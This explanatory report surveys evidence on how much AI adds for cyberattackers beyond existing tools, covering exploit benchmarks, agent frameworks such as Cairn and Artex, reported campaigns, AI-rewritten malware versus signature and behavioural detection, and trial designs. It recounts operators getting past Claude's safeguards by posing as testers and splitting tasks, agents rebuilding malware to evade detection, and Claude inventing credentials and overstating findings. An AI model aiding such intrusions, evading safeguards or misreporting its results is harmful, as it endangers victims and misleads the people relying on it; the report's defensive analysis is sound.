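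Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer, harder tests, because it had nearly reached the maximum score on some older ones. In ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, models try to exploit 898 real flaws with the standard protections turned off. Some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit, so Epoch AI treats 65 per cent as a perfect score. Some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

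The trend line consists entirely of AI models, so it doesn't show how much a model adds for an attacker. A model well ahead of the line could add little if the attacker can already download a working exploit, and a model on the line could add a great deal if the attacker can't. The Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests have the same limitation, because Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos Preview only with earlier Claude models.

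Adding existing tools to such a test would be fairly simple. Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test counts an exploit as successful if it reads a secret file through the vulnerable version of the program but not through the patched one. That check works no matter who or what wrote the exploit. Researchers could add these groups:

| Control group | What it would use | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
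| Published exploits | Search engines and exploit databases, as they stood on a fixed day after each patch | How many flaws an attacker can exploit without writing anything |
| Exploit framework | Every Metasploit module that matches the target | How many need only a ready-made module |
| Automatic exploit generation | Fuzzing and symbolic execution, with the same computing budget as the model | How far older automated methods get |
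| Specialist | A paid expert with debuggers and Ghidra | The time and money that AI could save |

If the specialists also attempted some of the flaws with AI, the difference between their results with and without it would be the uplift over tools, Y(1,1) − Y(1,0). Researchers would need to choose at random which flaws each specialist attempts with AI and which without, since a specialist who has already exploited a flaw will be faster the second time.

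The first two groups would score zero on a true zero-day, and the first three would probably score close to zero on recently patched flaws in Firefox or Windows, so leaving them out may not have distorted those results much. Leaving out the specialist matters more, but adding one would also take the most time. Carlini and colleagues write that turning a patch into an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. At a week per flaw, one expert would need nine months for Xiao and colleagues' 39 flaws. For simple web flaws like those in Fang and colleagues' test, the published exploits matter most, and checking for them would take an afternoon.

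### Capability and use

A model's ability to write exploits helps attackers only if they use it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities. Yet VulnCheck found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026).

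If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, attackers are exploiting twice as many. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, whereas 1.4 per cent of the 48,150 flaws published in 2025 would be about 670. Google's narrower count also rose. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher.

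The percentage is hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not divide one count by the other, since the total has grown partly because more organisations can now register vulnerabilities. The result also depends on which exploited flaws are counted. VulnCheck's figure for flaws published in 2025 was 422 out of more than 40,000, or about 1 per cent, according to CyberScoop. A list of exploited flaws also counts each flaw once, whether one gang uses it or a hundred do. If AI helped many more people exploit the same few flaws, the number of attacks would rise but the percentage would stay the same.

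*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a separate VulnCheck analysis of flaws discovered by AI found that attackers had exploited only 1 per cent of them by July 2026. It also cites a VulnCheck researcher who said that AI was so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. The 1 per cent figure is weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers write exploits, because they can use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found. Criminals who find a flaw with AI also have no reason to report how they found it.

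Attackers might not use most of the exploits that AI could write. Many attackers already have working exploits, and a new one doesn't help them move through a network or collect a ransom. Anthropic also limited access to Mythos Preview, and Xiao and colleagues tested the company's public models with the safeguards turned off, so criminals may not have been able to get the same results.

The speed of attacks has changed more than the share of flaws exploited. KIberblick reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and exploit known flaws faster. But published exploits still matter. The security company CrowdStrike found that when a public exploit was available, 88 per cent of attacks began within 48 hours of its publication. If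 AI helps researchers write and publish exploits sooner, attackers can benefit without using AI themselves.

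## AI agents that operate existing hacking tools

Attackers who already have working exploits still need someone to choose and run their tools, and an AI agent can do that job. The agent runs a tool, such as a port scanner, reads the output and uses it to decide what to run next. It repeats this until it reaches its goal or runs out of options. Security researchers call this orchestration. The baseline for measuring what the agent adds is a person who runs the same tools by hand, or a script that runs them in a set order.

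Cairn is a free program that coordinates AI agents. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study by the security company NorForge, explains that the operator enters a starting point and a goal. Each agent posts what it discovers as a "fact" on a shared board, then chooses an "intent", which is what it will try next. The other agents can use every fact on the board, and the operator can add hints.

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an attack that shows why the loop matters. Cairn's agents found a flaw in a login form that let them read the site's database, which contained the one-time codes needed to log in. They used one to enter the administrator's panel, uploaded a program through it, and used a careless setting to take full control of the server. They then found a password on a shared drive that let them take over the company's blog as well.

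AutoSploit couldn't have done this, because it runs exploits that match a search term and doesn't use the results to plan anything. A skilled person could have followed the same route with ordinary tools, since every weakness along it was of a familiar kind.

Researchers can measure how much the tools contribute by changing them and keeping the model the same. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, using ten prepared networks of 25 to 50 machines. Models that had to write their own commands didn't fully succeed on any network. The researchers then added Incalmo, a software layer that converts a whole task specified by the model, such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, into the necessary commands. With Incalmo, models succeeded on nine of the ten networks.

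The models of early 2025 therefore needed conventional software to succeed. Current models are much better at writing commands and probably need it less. The early 2025 models still chose which of Incalmo's tasks to run, and comparing them with a script that ran those tasks in a fixed order would show how much their choices added.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an attack system called Zealot and gave it a single instruction in a test cloud network. According to a summary on daily.dev, Zealot's agents stole credentials, gave themselves more access and copied a database. They sometimes needed human help, and they exploited existing configuration mistakes rather than creating new ways in.

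### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

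The group relied mostly on open-source tools that penetration testers use, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for exploiting databases. It wrote its own code mainly to connect Claude to those tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other software. To get around Claude's safety training, the operators pretended to work for security firms that were testing defences. They also split the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

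Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to exploitation, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a target, find a flaw, write and test an exploit, use it and look around inside | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes, to review the findings and approve the attack |
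| Log in to a database, extract accounts and passwords, and sort them by value | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes, to review the results and approve what to take |

In both examples the operator's share of the total time is at most 14 per cent. That share doesn't measure uplift, since Nmap also does nearly all of the scanning when someone runs it, and people were using it long before AI agents. Uplift depends on how long the same operators would have taken with the same tools but without Claude, and Anthropic gives no estimate of that.

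Checking Claude's results also took up some of the time saved, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic also suggests that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks like this one. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group behind it as well resourced and professionally coordinated. It is an example of what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift, because capable attackers handled more targets with less effort.

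### Nothing new, or cheaper labour?

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and other critics responded that the attackers had done nothing new. Some compared AI agents to Metasploit, which also made hacking more convenient. Anthropic doesn't really dispute that the tools weren't new, since it writes that the group's custom work focused on integration "rather than novel capabilities". The results also weren't remarkable, because a skilled team with the same scanners might well have broken into a handful of the 30 targets.

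The reply is that AI agents work faster and save human labour. Metasploit's user has to pick a module and decide what to do after it works, while Claude did much of that itself, against several targets at once. If Murphy and Stone are right that a shortage of skilled attackers protects many companies, cheaper labour could lead to many more victims without any new technique.

The operation's request rate is weaker evidence of AI's effect on speed than it sounds, because an ordinary scanner is also far faster than a person. At its peak the operation made several requests a second, a rate Anthropic calls physically impossible for people. The more important measure is how quickly the attackers got through the steps that used to require someone to think.

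An experiment on prepared networks could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give skilled operators the same tools throughout and randomly choose which networks the operators attack with an agent's help. The researchers would also run a fixed script on every network.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The script breaks into nearly as many networks as the agent | The critics are right, and existing automation explains most of the success |
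| Operators succeed equally often with and without the agent, but spend far less time with it | The gain is in labour |
| Operators with the agent break into networks that they otherwise can't | The agent adds capability as well |

In the closest real-world parallel to this comparison, Unit 42 tracked an attacker who used an AI agent and also exploited flaws by hand. The attacker ran the Chinese model DeepSeek through Hermes, a free agent program, and sent it instructions over the messaging service Telegram. The agent found targets with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, then looked for exploit tools and launched attacks without further help.

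The attacker's manual work was more successful than the fully automated attacks. According to Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, security settings on the targets stopped the automated attacks, while the attacker manually stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* adds that the attacker didn't fully compromise any intended target.

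This supports the critics only slightly. Nobody assigned targets to the two methods at random, so the agent may have faced the harder ones. Other attackers, including some who used Cairn, have also succeeded with DeepSeek models.

### How many organisations did Cairn's users breach?

Reports on Cairn give victim counts ranging from two to more than 100, mainly because they describe different operations. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups of attackers. The main figures come from four investigations.

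Sela, who works for the security company Gambit, recovered a server belonging to a criminal who was attacking online retailers. NorForge found Cairn control panels that attackers had left open on the internet, and Reuters reported on the largest operation in a story that Claims Journal republished as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers a suspected espionage campaign. Greig's *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (2026) reports that Amazon's investigators found a server that someone was using to attack universities in East Asia.

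| Investigation | Period in 2026 | Attempts | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | 10–15 September | 105 projects | at least 27 companies |
| NorForge and Reuters | from 25 September | over 1,200 websites | over 100 companies |
| Unit 42 | August and September | 25 operations against at least 19 organisations | 10 organisations |
| Amazon | found on 10 September | – | 2 universities |

NorForge counted 1,100 projects on 14 panels. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that this figure is separate from Reuters' count of websites.

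The same person could be behind both retail campaigns. Both operators wrote in Chinese and attacked online shops, and the one Gambit described was still active when Sela published the findings on 22 September, three days before Reuters' start date. The four investigations cover about 110 victims if every company in Gambit's count also appears in Reuters' count, and about 140 if none does. Either figure is a minimum, because Sela believes that the campaign Gambit described has hit at least tens of other companies since July.

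The success rates are even harder to compare. NorForge estimated that about 10 per cent of projects succeeded, but Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) notes that the groups studied had different standards for success. Unit 42's figure of 10 out of 19 is for organisations rather than operations. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) explains that the researchers couldn't link every operation to a target, so nobody knows how many of the 25 operations worked.

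Some of the evidence also comes from the agents' own reports. This is a weakness because Claude often made false claims in the 2025 campaign. Sela checked many of the reports against stolen data on the server and malicious code on the victims' websites, and found those reports accurate.

### What the agents did in those attacks

Gambit's operator combined three free AI programs. Strix looked for flaws, Cairn exploited them, and Hermes managed the campaign. The operator stole at least 600,000 card records from two companies and infected five companies' websites with code that copies customers' card details. Gaining access usually took less than a day and cost perhaps tens of dollars in model fees per target.

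The operator typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions, about seven or eight per session. Most were very short, such as an instruction to read a report and start. But some showed knowledge of hacking. For example, the operator asked the agent to test an administrator's password first, and asked whether malicious code on a website would attract attention. The agents apparently saved a lot of work for someone who already knew how to do it. They could also be clumsy, and in one case an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data.

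In the espionage campaign, the operators often typed little more than a website address and a one-line goal. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports that the agents guessed weak passwords, got around login checks, and exploited exposed cloud services and old, publicly known vulnerabilities. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. It thinks one operator or a small team attacked all 19 organisations within two weeks.

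The AI accounts for only part of that pace. Before one attack on a supplier of chip-making equipment, somebody had already collected shared passwords for several sites and the addresses of the company's remote-access gateways. The operators had also added their own package of exploitation skills, which the public version of Cairn lacks.

The attackers tried three models, and apparently switched from DeepSeek V4 Flash to the stronger V4 Pro when a target proved hard to breach. Success rates for each model on the same targets would have shown how much the model mattered when the tools stayed the same. Unit 42 couldn't calculate these rates because it couldn't link operations to targets.

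Amazon's case is the main exception to the pattern of old flaws. Cairn's agents found a vulnerability in a free program that uses AI to help label medical images. Amazon found no fix, warning or earlier mention of it, and concluded with high confidence that it was a zero-day, for which Metasploit could not have had a module. The attacker used it to break into one university and then another.

The flaw was a path traversal, which lets someone reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to use. Web scanners such as ZAP also test for this type of flaw, so one of them might have found it. In one failed attempt, the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, though a simple script can also guess passwords.

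### Artex and CyberStrikeAI

Artex is another free program for penetration testing with AI, first released in July 2026. The security company Arete says it turns plain-language directions into commands, which its agents carry out. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers were using Artex against banks, government agencies, law firms and other targets.

TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) reports that some attackers compromised a system less than three hours after first targeting it. The tool, Artex, usually starts with a quick scan, tries simple flaws and exposed or stolen passwords, then moves towards databases and mailboxes. The FBI describes these intrusions as "noisy", but defenders may still respond too late.

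Three hours is hard to interpret without a baseline, because someone with a stolen password can log in within a minute. Passwords were a major factor in several of these cases. Attackers got into the security company Barracuda with a credential for an outside service that the company had stopped using but never cancelled. Many of the breaches at South Korean financial institutions were due to weak security, such as missing two-factor authentication. Artex may have found these openings sooner than a person would have, but it didn't need a sophisticated exploit to use them.

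The number of victims can be a poor measure of what AI did in an attack, as the largest case shows. Attackers used Artex to break into ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, and from there reached the Microsoft cloud accounts of at least 2,250 of its customers. That number reflects ConnectWise's access to its customers' systems as much as anything Artex added, since a person who broke into ConnectWise by hand might have reached the same accounts.

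CyberStrikeAI divides an attack among specialised agents. According to Cyberwarzone, it uses Claude and DeepSeek to plan attacks, write code and assess vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three operations that researchers at the security company TrendAI reconstructed from attackers' servers. The operations relied on AI to very different degrees.

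| Role of AI | Activity | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 44 agents ran the whole process through CyberStrikeAI | A short period in October 2026 | Tested for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations |
| A model helped a person plan and write tools | 24 days in August and September | Stole land and business records, passwords and emails in one intrusion |
| A model only helped write tools and scripts | At least six campaigns from January to October | Attacked network devices with published flaws and existing credentials |

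The automated operation quickly tested many organisations for weaknesses, which isn't the same as breaking into them. The theft in the second operation began with a server that still had its default password. Because the operators and their targets differed, the table can't show how much AI helped any of the operators. TrendAI concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

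An attack involves more than finding a way in. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found attackers using CyberStrikeAI after they had broken into schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that the program helped them go from exploring a network to controlling all of it. Italy's cyber security agency warned that agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, a step that used to depend on the operator's skill.

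ThreatBook, a Chinese company, bought CyberStrikeAI in September and withdrew the free version in November. By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies, and some remain available. Artex's developer has also taken down the tool's original page. Attackers who have copies can keep using them with any model they can get, so these programs are part of the baseline for judging any new model, just as Metasploit is.

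### Can novices do this?

Most of these operators seem to have had some skill or support. The best-known exception is a case from June 2026, in which a beginner reportedly used "vague, low-skill prompts" in the coding agents Claude and Codex to breach 14 companies (Fadilpašić, 2026). The agents did the routine work, and the hacker left several serious gaps in his own work.

This is capability uplift for someone who couldn't have carried out the attacks otherwise. The attacker's short prompts alone don't prove that he lacked the skill, because Gambit's operator also typed very short prompts while showing a fair knowledge of hacking. His careless mistakes are better evidence. Even so, the right baseline is what he could have done with AutoSploit, published exploits or a few hundred dollars' worth of stolen access. If the companies had simple weaknesses, he might have breached some of them without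 AI.

In January and February 2026, an attacker broke into Fortinet firewalls. Amazon's investigators judged that the attacker had limited technical ability and used several commercial AI tools to plan the attacks, write programs and generate commands. The attacker got in through weak passwords and control pages left open to the internet, without exploiting any software flaws in the firewalls. Criminals have long used scripts to guess passwords on exposed devices, so AI may have added more after the break-ins, when a novice with only a script wouldn't have known what to do next.

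Cases like these can show that a novice succeeded with AI, but not how many others tried and failed, because a criminal who asks an agent for help and fails rarely leaves evidence.

### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre judged the attacks to be faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

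Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, also found agents using standard hacking tools in the campaigns they tracked. But Gambit, NorForge, Amazon and TrendAI all got their evidence from servers that attackers had failed to protect, so careless attackers are overrepresented. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels and assumes that state groups know how to secure theirs. More careful attackers may be using AI in ways that nobody has reported.

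The centre's judgement is consistent with both sides of the argument about the 2025 campaign. The techniques are old, as the critics said, but agents have made them faster and cheaper to use.

### Adapting old software to set a record

Agents can also get more out of existing software by rewriting it. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and researchers measure progress in factoring with a public list of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that two engineers broke it with AI coding agents in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with its agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude.

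The agents adapted open-source factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The method came from the existing software, and the agents did much of the engineering. Comparing the new records with the old one would also credit the agents with gains from the hardware. A better baseline is what a specialist could achieve by adapting the same software to the same GPUs by hand.

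The time saved could still be large, since nobody had publicly beaten the old record in six years even though the software was free. Weis said many organisations with large numbers of data-centre GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, an older size that some systems still use.

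## Whether unfamiliar AI-written code evades defences built for known tools

Most of the tools that AI agents run are public, so security companies can study them and update their products to detect them, but they can't have studied a program that an AI model has just written. If such a program gets past defences that would have stopped Metasploit, AI gives the attacker uplift even if the program does nothing Metasploit can't.

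### Signatures and behaviour

Security products detect attacks in two main ways. Signature detection looks for known patterns, such as a sequence of bytes in a malicious file or a phrase in the traffic that malware sends. It is quick and can stop a file before anyone opens it, but someone has to see the malware first and write the signature. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs. A program that opens a folder of private documents, compresses them and sends them to an unknown server is suspicious however its code is written. This method takes more computing power, and it can cause false alarms because a backup program does much the same thing.

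Signatures work well when attackers use the same tools. Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, explain that attackers save time by building malware from toolkits such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. The resulting programs share code, so one signature can catch many of them, and defenders share new signatures with one another. A tool therefore becomes less useful to attackers as it becomes better known. This may be why Cobalt Strike's Beacon became much rarer in Mandiant's ransomware cases, although attackers could have had other reasons to switch.

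A test that gives people Metasploit on a network with no defences overstates what they could do with Metasploit against a company that runs up-to-date security software. The test therefore sets the baseline for existing tools too high.

### Disguises that criminals could already buy

AI could help attackers evade signature-based antivirus software by writing a new program for each attack, so that no signature exists when the attack begins. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an attack that the security company Huntress investigated in June. The attacker ran an AI-written script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which listed the users and computers on the victim's network. Antivirus software had no signature to match it against. But the unfamiliar code covered only one step of the attack. The attacker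 had logged in through Remote Desktop with stolen credentials and used legitimate cloud tools to take the data, as intruders without AI do.

Malware authors were also avoiding signatures decades before AI could help. Polymorphic malware encrypts the same code differently in each copy, while metamorphic malware rewrites its code (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026, *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*). Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware (not the Hutchins of the kill-chain paper), told the security company Expel that such software works very well and is for sale on underground markets. He sees no reason for criminals to adopt "a worse version of an existing technology" just because it uses AI (Scholes, 2026, *AI malware*).

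To see how much this matters to the baseline, suppose an attack would succeed 40 per cent of the time if nobody detected the malware.

| What the attacker runs | Attacks that defenders stop by detecting it | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Known tool, assuming no detection | 0% | 40% |
| Known tool | 75% | 10% |
| Known tool, disguised with existing software | 50% | 20% |
| Code rewritten by AI | 40% | 24% |

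AI gives this attacker a gain of 14 points over the known tool but only 4 over the disguised one. If researchers assumed that the known tool goes undetected, AI would appear to make the attacker 16 points worse off.

Disguising malware also doesn't change what it has to do. A program that steals a file must open the file and send it somewhere, whether a person or a model wrote it. Unit 42 similarly argues that attack techniques depend on the technology of the system under attack. Hutchins goes further and says that behavioural detection has already solved the problem of self-rewriting malware. That is too strong, since ransomware gangs still get into companies that have security products, and some criminals sell programs that switch those products off.

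### Testing rewritten code against both kinds of detection

Roedig and colleagues tested both methods on a simple script that copied a folder and sent it to a server. They asked Cursor, an AI coding tool, to write the script and a signature that would detect it. Cursor then wrote a version that the signature missed, and a new signature to detect that version. The researchers repeated this until they had six new versions, each of which had evaded every earlier signature. They then ran all seven scripts with behavioural monitoring, which recorded the same actions each time.

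The experiment shows that AI can change a program's code without changing its behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how well each kind of detection works in practice. Cursor wrote narrow signatures, and Roedig and colleagues think a person would probably have written broader ones. The researchers made behavioural detection easier by writing rules for the exact folder and server the script used, whereas a real defender wouldn't know the attacker's server in advance. The monitoring program also checked each action separately, so it couldn't recognise the sequence of reading private files and then sending them out.

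*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* reports a much better result for signatures. Hortea and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly write a program that finds, encrypts and sends out files, and kept only the versions that worked. Each working version cost $0.41 when the model repeated the task and $0.73 when the researchers told it to vary the code. The versions differed enough to confuse some machine-learning methods that group related malware, but a single signature matched all of them because parts of the code never changed.

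The result shows that code can look very different to a reader and still contain a pattern that a scanner can match. It doesn't show that one signature would stop a real campaign, because Hortea and colleagues found theirs by analysing the whole collection, whereas a defender may have only one or two samples. They also warn that malware with a different design could be harder to catch.

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) supports the distinction between code and behaviour in another language, PowerShell, which administrators use to manage Windows. The text of the AI-written scripts often differed greatly from that of the real malware they imitated, but the scripts did the same harmful things. The models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and could run on consumer hardware, so an attacker could produce such code without an AI company's service.

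### Is AI-written malware harder to detect than other new malware?

Some detection rates for AI-written malware are very low. In *MalGEN* (2025), researchers generated samples with several models and submitted them to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with more than 75 antivirus engines. Only three to five engines flagged the median sample, depending on the model. *MalGEN* attributes this to the samples' structure, which differs from the patterns that existing products look for.

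Scanners might have missed new human-written malware just as often, but the figures include no such samples. By contrast, more than a third of leading scanners detected PromptLock, a proof of concept for AI-powered ransomware, and more than half detected QuietVault, a program that uses AI to help steal passwords, according to Assured Intelligence (2025). Defenders had already studied both programs when those figures appeared. The gap in detection rates may therefore have more to do with how well defenders knew each program than with AI, although the programs also differ in what they do.

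Detection also depends on how someone uses AI. Roedig and colleagues cite a study that used language models to make malware in two ways. VirusTotal's engines missed the malware made one way but consistently detected the rest, so a single detection rate for "AI malware" means little.

*LLMalMorph* (2025) comes closest to comparing AI with existing ways of disguising malware. It used a language model to make new variants of ten known malware samples, and compared them with variants from Malguise, an earlier research program that doesn't use a language model. On the scanning service Hybrid Analysis, the AI variants reduced detection more than Malguise's did for every sample, but only by about 3 per cent on average and 4.1 per cent at most. This is some evidence that AI can do slightly better than an older automated method, but it doesn't show how AI compares with the disguise software that criminals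 sell, which may be better or worse than Malguise.

A stronger test would start with malware that no scanner has seen. Defenders would use commercially sold software to disguise some copies, have a model rewrite others and leave the rest unchanged. They would then run all the copies against complete security products with behavioural detection switched on. The unchanged copies are needed to separate the effect of AI from the advantage that any new malware has. Repeating the test a month later would show how quickly each group lost its advantage.

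### What defenders have found outside the laboratory

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes five malware families that use language models or contain text meant to mislead AI-powered security systems. Attackers had used three of them in real operations, including PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL uses an open model to generate commands that collect documents, then runs them and sends the results to the attackers. Another family, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to have Google's Gemini rewrite its code every hour to avoid antivirus software. But PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, with its self-updating function turned off, and Google saw no sign that it could compromise a victim.

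The evidence changed only gradually over the following months. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that gets part of its code from Gemini while it runs. Google thought this was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group. The May edition lists four malware families that use AI for disguise, two of which Russia-linked attackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. It calls such uses "often experimental" and gives no detection rates for the four families. Comments in the code of CANFAIL, one of the two used against Ukrainian organisations, identified the parts that served only as camouflage.

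Other analysts have noticed signs of AI authorship, such as emojis in the comments. These signs help them work out who or what wrote a program, but they are weak evidence that it is malicious, since models also put emojis in harmless code.

The largest count comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and looked for them on computers that run Palo Alto Networks' security software. It found 12, and the company's products detected and blocked them all with methods that also catch ordinary malware. Most of the other samples were demonstrations, security tests or malware that only used an AI brand as bait.

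Unit 42 concludes that "the AI component does not evade detection". The 12 samples are thin support for that:

- Seven were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, which researchers think a language model partly wrote.
- At least two others qualified because of AI-themed branding or bait, which says nothing about whether AI-written code is hard to detect.
- The records of infected computers end in June 2025, before the release of the models that agents now use.

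The search method is a bigger problem because Unit 42 looked for exact copies of files that somebody had already collected. That search will miss a program that an attacker has AI write for a single victim, such as the Huntress script. Unit 42 also sells the products it assessed, and it doesn't report how often they stop comparable malware without AI.

One of the 12, a fake recipe program that reached more than 50 organisations, does show why companies use several kinds of detection together. A publisher's certificate at first kept it from triggering static checks, which examine a file without running it. Behavioural analysis then raised suspicions, and a test in an isolated system confirmed that it was malware. Unit 42 describes its AI element as branding, so the attackers got past the first check without needing AI to write unfamiliar code.

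### What remains when disguise software is the baseline

AI's clearest advantage over existing ways of disguising malware is that it saves attackers work after defenders recognise a tool. *Касперский нашёл вредонос?* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which AI agents monitored whether security products detected the attackers' malware. When a product detected it, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware, and the attackers used the new versions in real attacks. Previously, a new signature might have halted a campaign while people worked out what had gone wrong. Anthropic thinks attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can issue new signatures.

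Existing software could already produce new copies of malware automatically, so what AI adds is the skilled work of diagnosing and repairing it. Antipov gives no figures for how long the new versions went undetected, and Anthropic chose the case because it was unusual. Hortea and colleagues report a low price in their test but give no price for a disguise service that does the same job, so their result doesn't show whether AI is cheaper.

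AI can also help a group stop relying on public tools. Google reports that the Iranian state group Muddy Water moved from public tools to its own malware and used Gemini for research while developing it. Switching to its own malware may have made the group harder to recognise, but the group also pasted a script into Gemini that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt its operations.

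Beginners may gain less. When Hutchins asked AI models for malware while posing as someone with no relevant knowledge, he usually got programs that didn't work. Posing as someone with moderate skill, he got common techniques, which security products detect most often. But an expert pretending to be a beginner is a weak substitute for real beginners, and Roedig and colleagues got a working script from a single short request. Their script did something simple, though, and every version was visible to behavioural monitoring.

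The target's defences therefore matter more than whether AI wrote the code. Against a company with good behavioural detection, unfamiliar code removes only one of several ways to get caught. Many routers, cameras and other small devices have too little computing power for such monitoring and rely on signatures. AI could add more against these devices, though an attacker with disguise software can already get past many of the same signatures without AI.

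## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

Researchers can recruit real beginners instead of having an expert pose as one, as Hutchins did. In a randomised controlled trial, they choose at random which beginners get AI and give everyone the same hacking tasks. The random choice matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined hackers.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies that compared people with and without AI, mostly on biology but also on cybersecurity and other subjects. The studies' control groups differed widely. Some participants had only web search or other non-AI tools, while others could consult human experts or use alternative software.

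### What the control group needs

To measure what AI adds to existing tools, a trial has to give the control group what a real attacker would have without AI. That includes web search, which attackers use to find instructions and published exploits. But internet access also lets the control group use chatbots. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Organisers can lend out restricted laptops or block AI websites. They can also offer an amnesty afterwards to encourage control participants who used AI to admit it, and then leave out their results.

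The control group also needs a standard set of security tools. An obvious choice is Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of them, including Nmap and Metasploit. In hacking exercises described by MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, every participant had a Kali machine with the tools needed for each challenge but no internet access. This setup gives everyone the same equipment, but participants can't look up an error message or download an exploit, so the baseline is lower than a real attacker's. The group with AI must have the same tools, or the trial won't measure what AI adds to them.

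If the task involves a known vulnerability, participants should be able to use public exploits that existed on a chosen date. In the GPT-4 test by Fang and colleagues, published exploits were available for 11 of the 15 flaws. If organisers create a flaw just for the trial, it has no public exploits, so the control group lacks help that attackers can get for many real targets.

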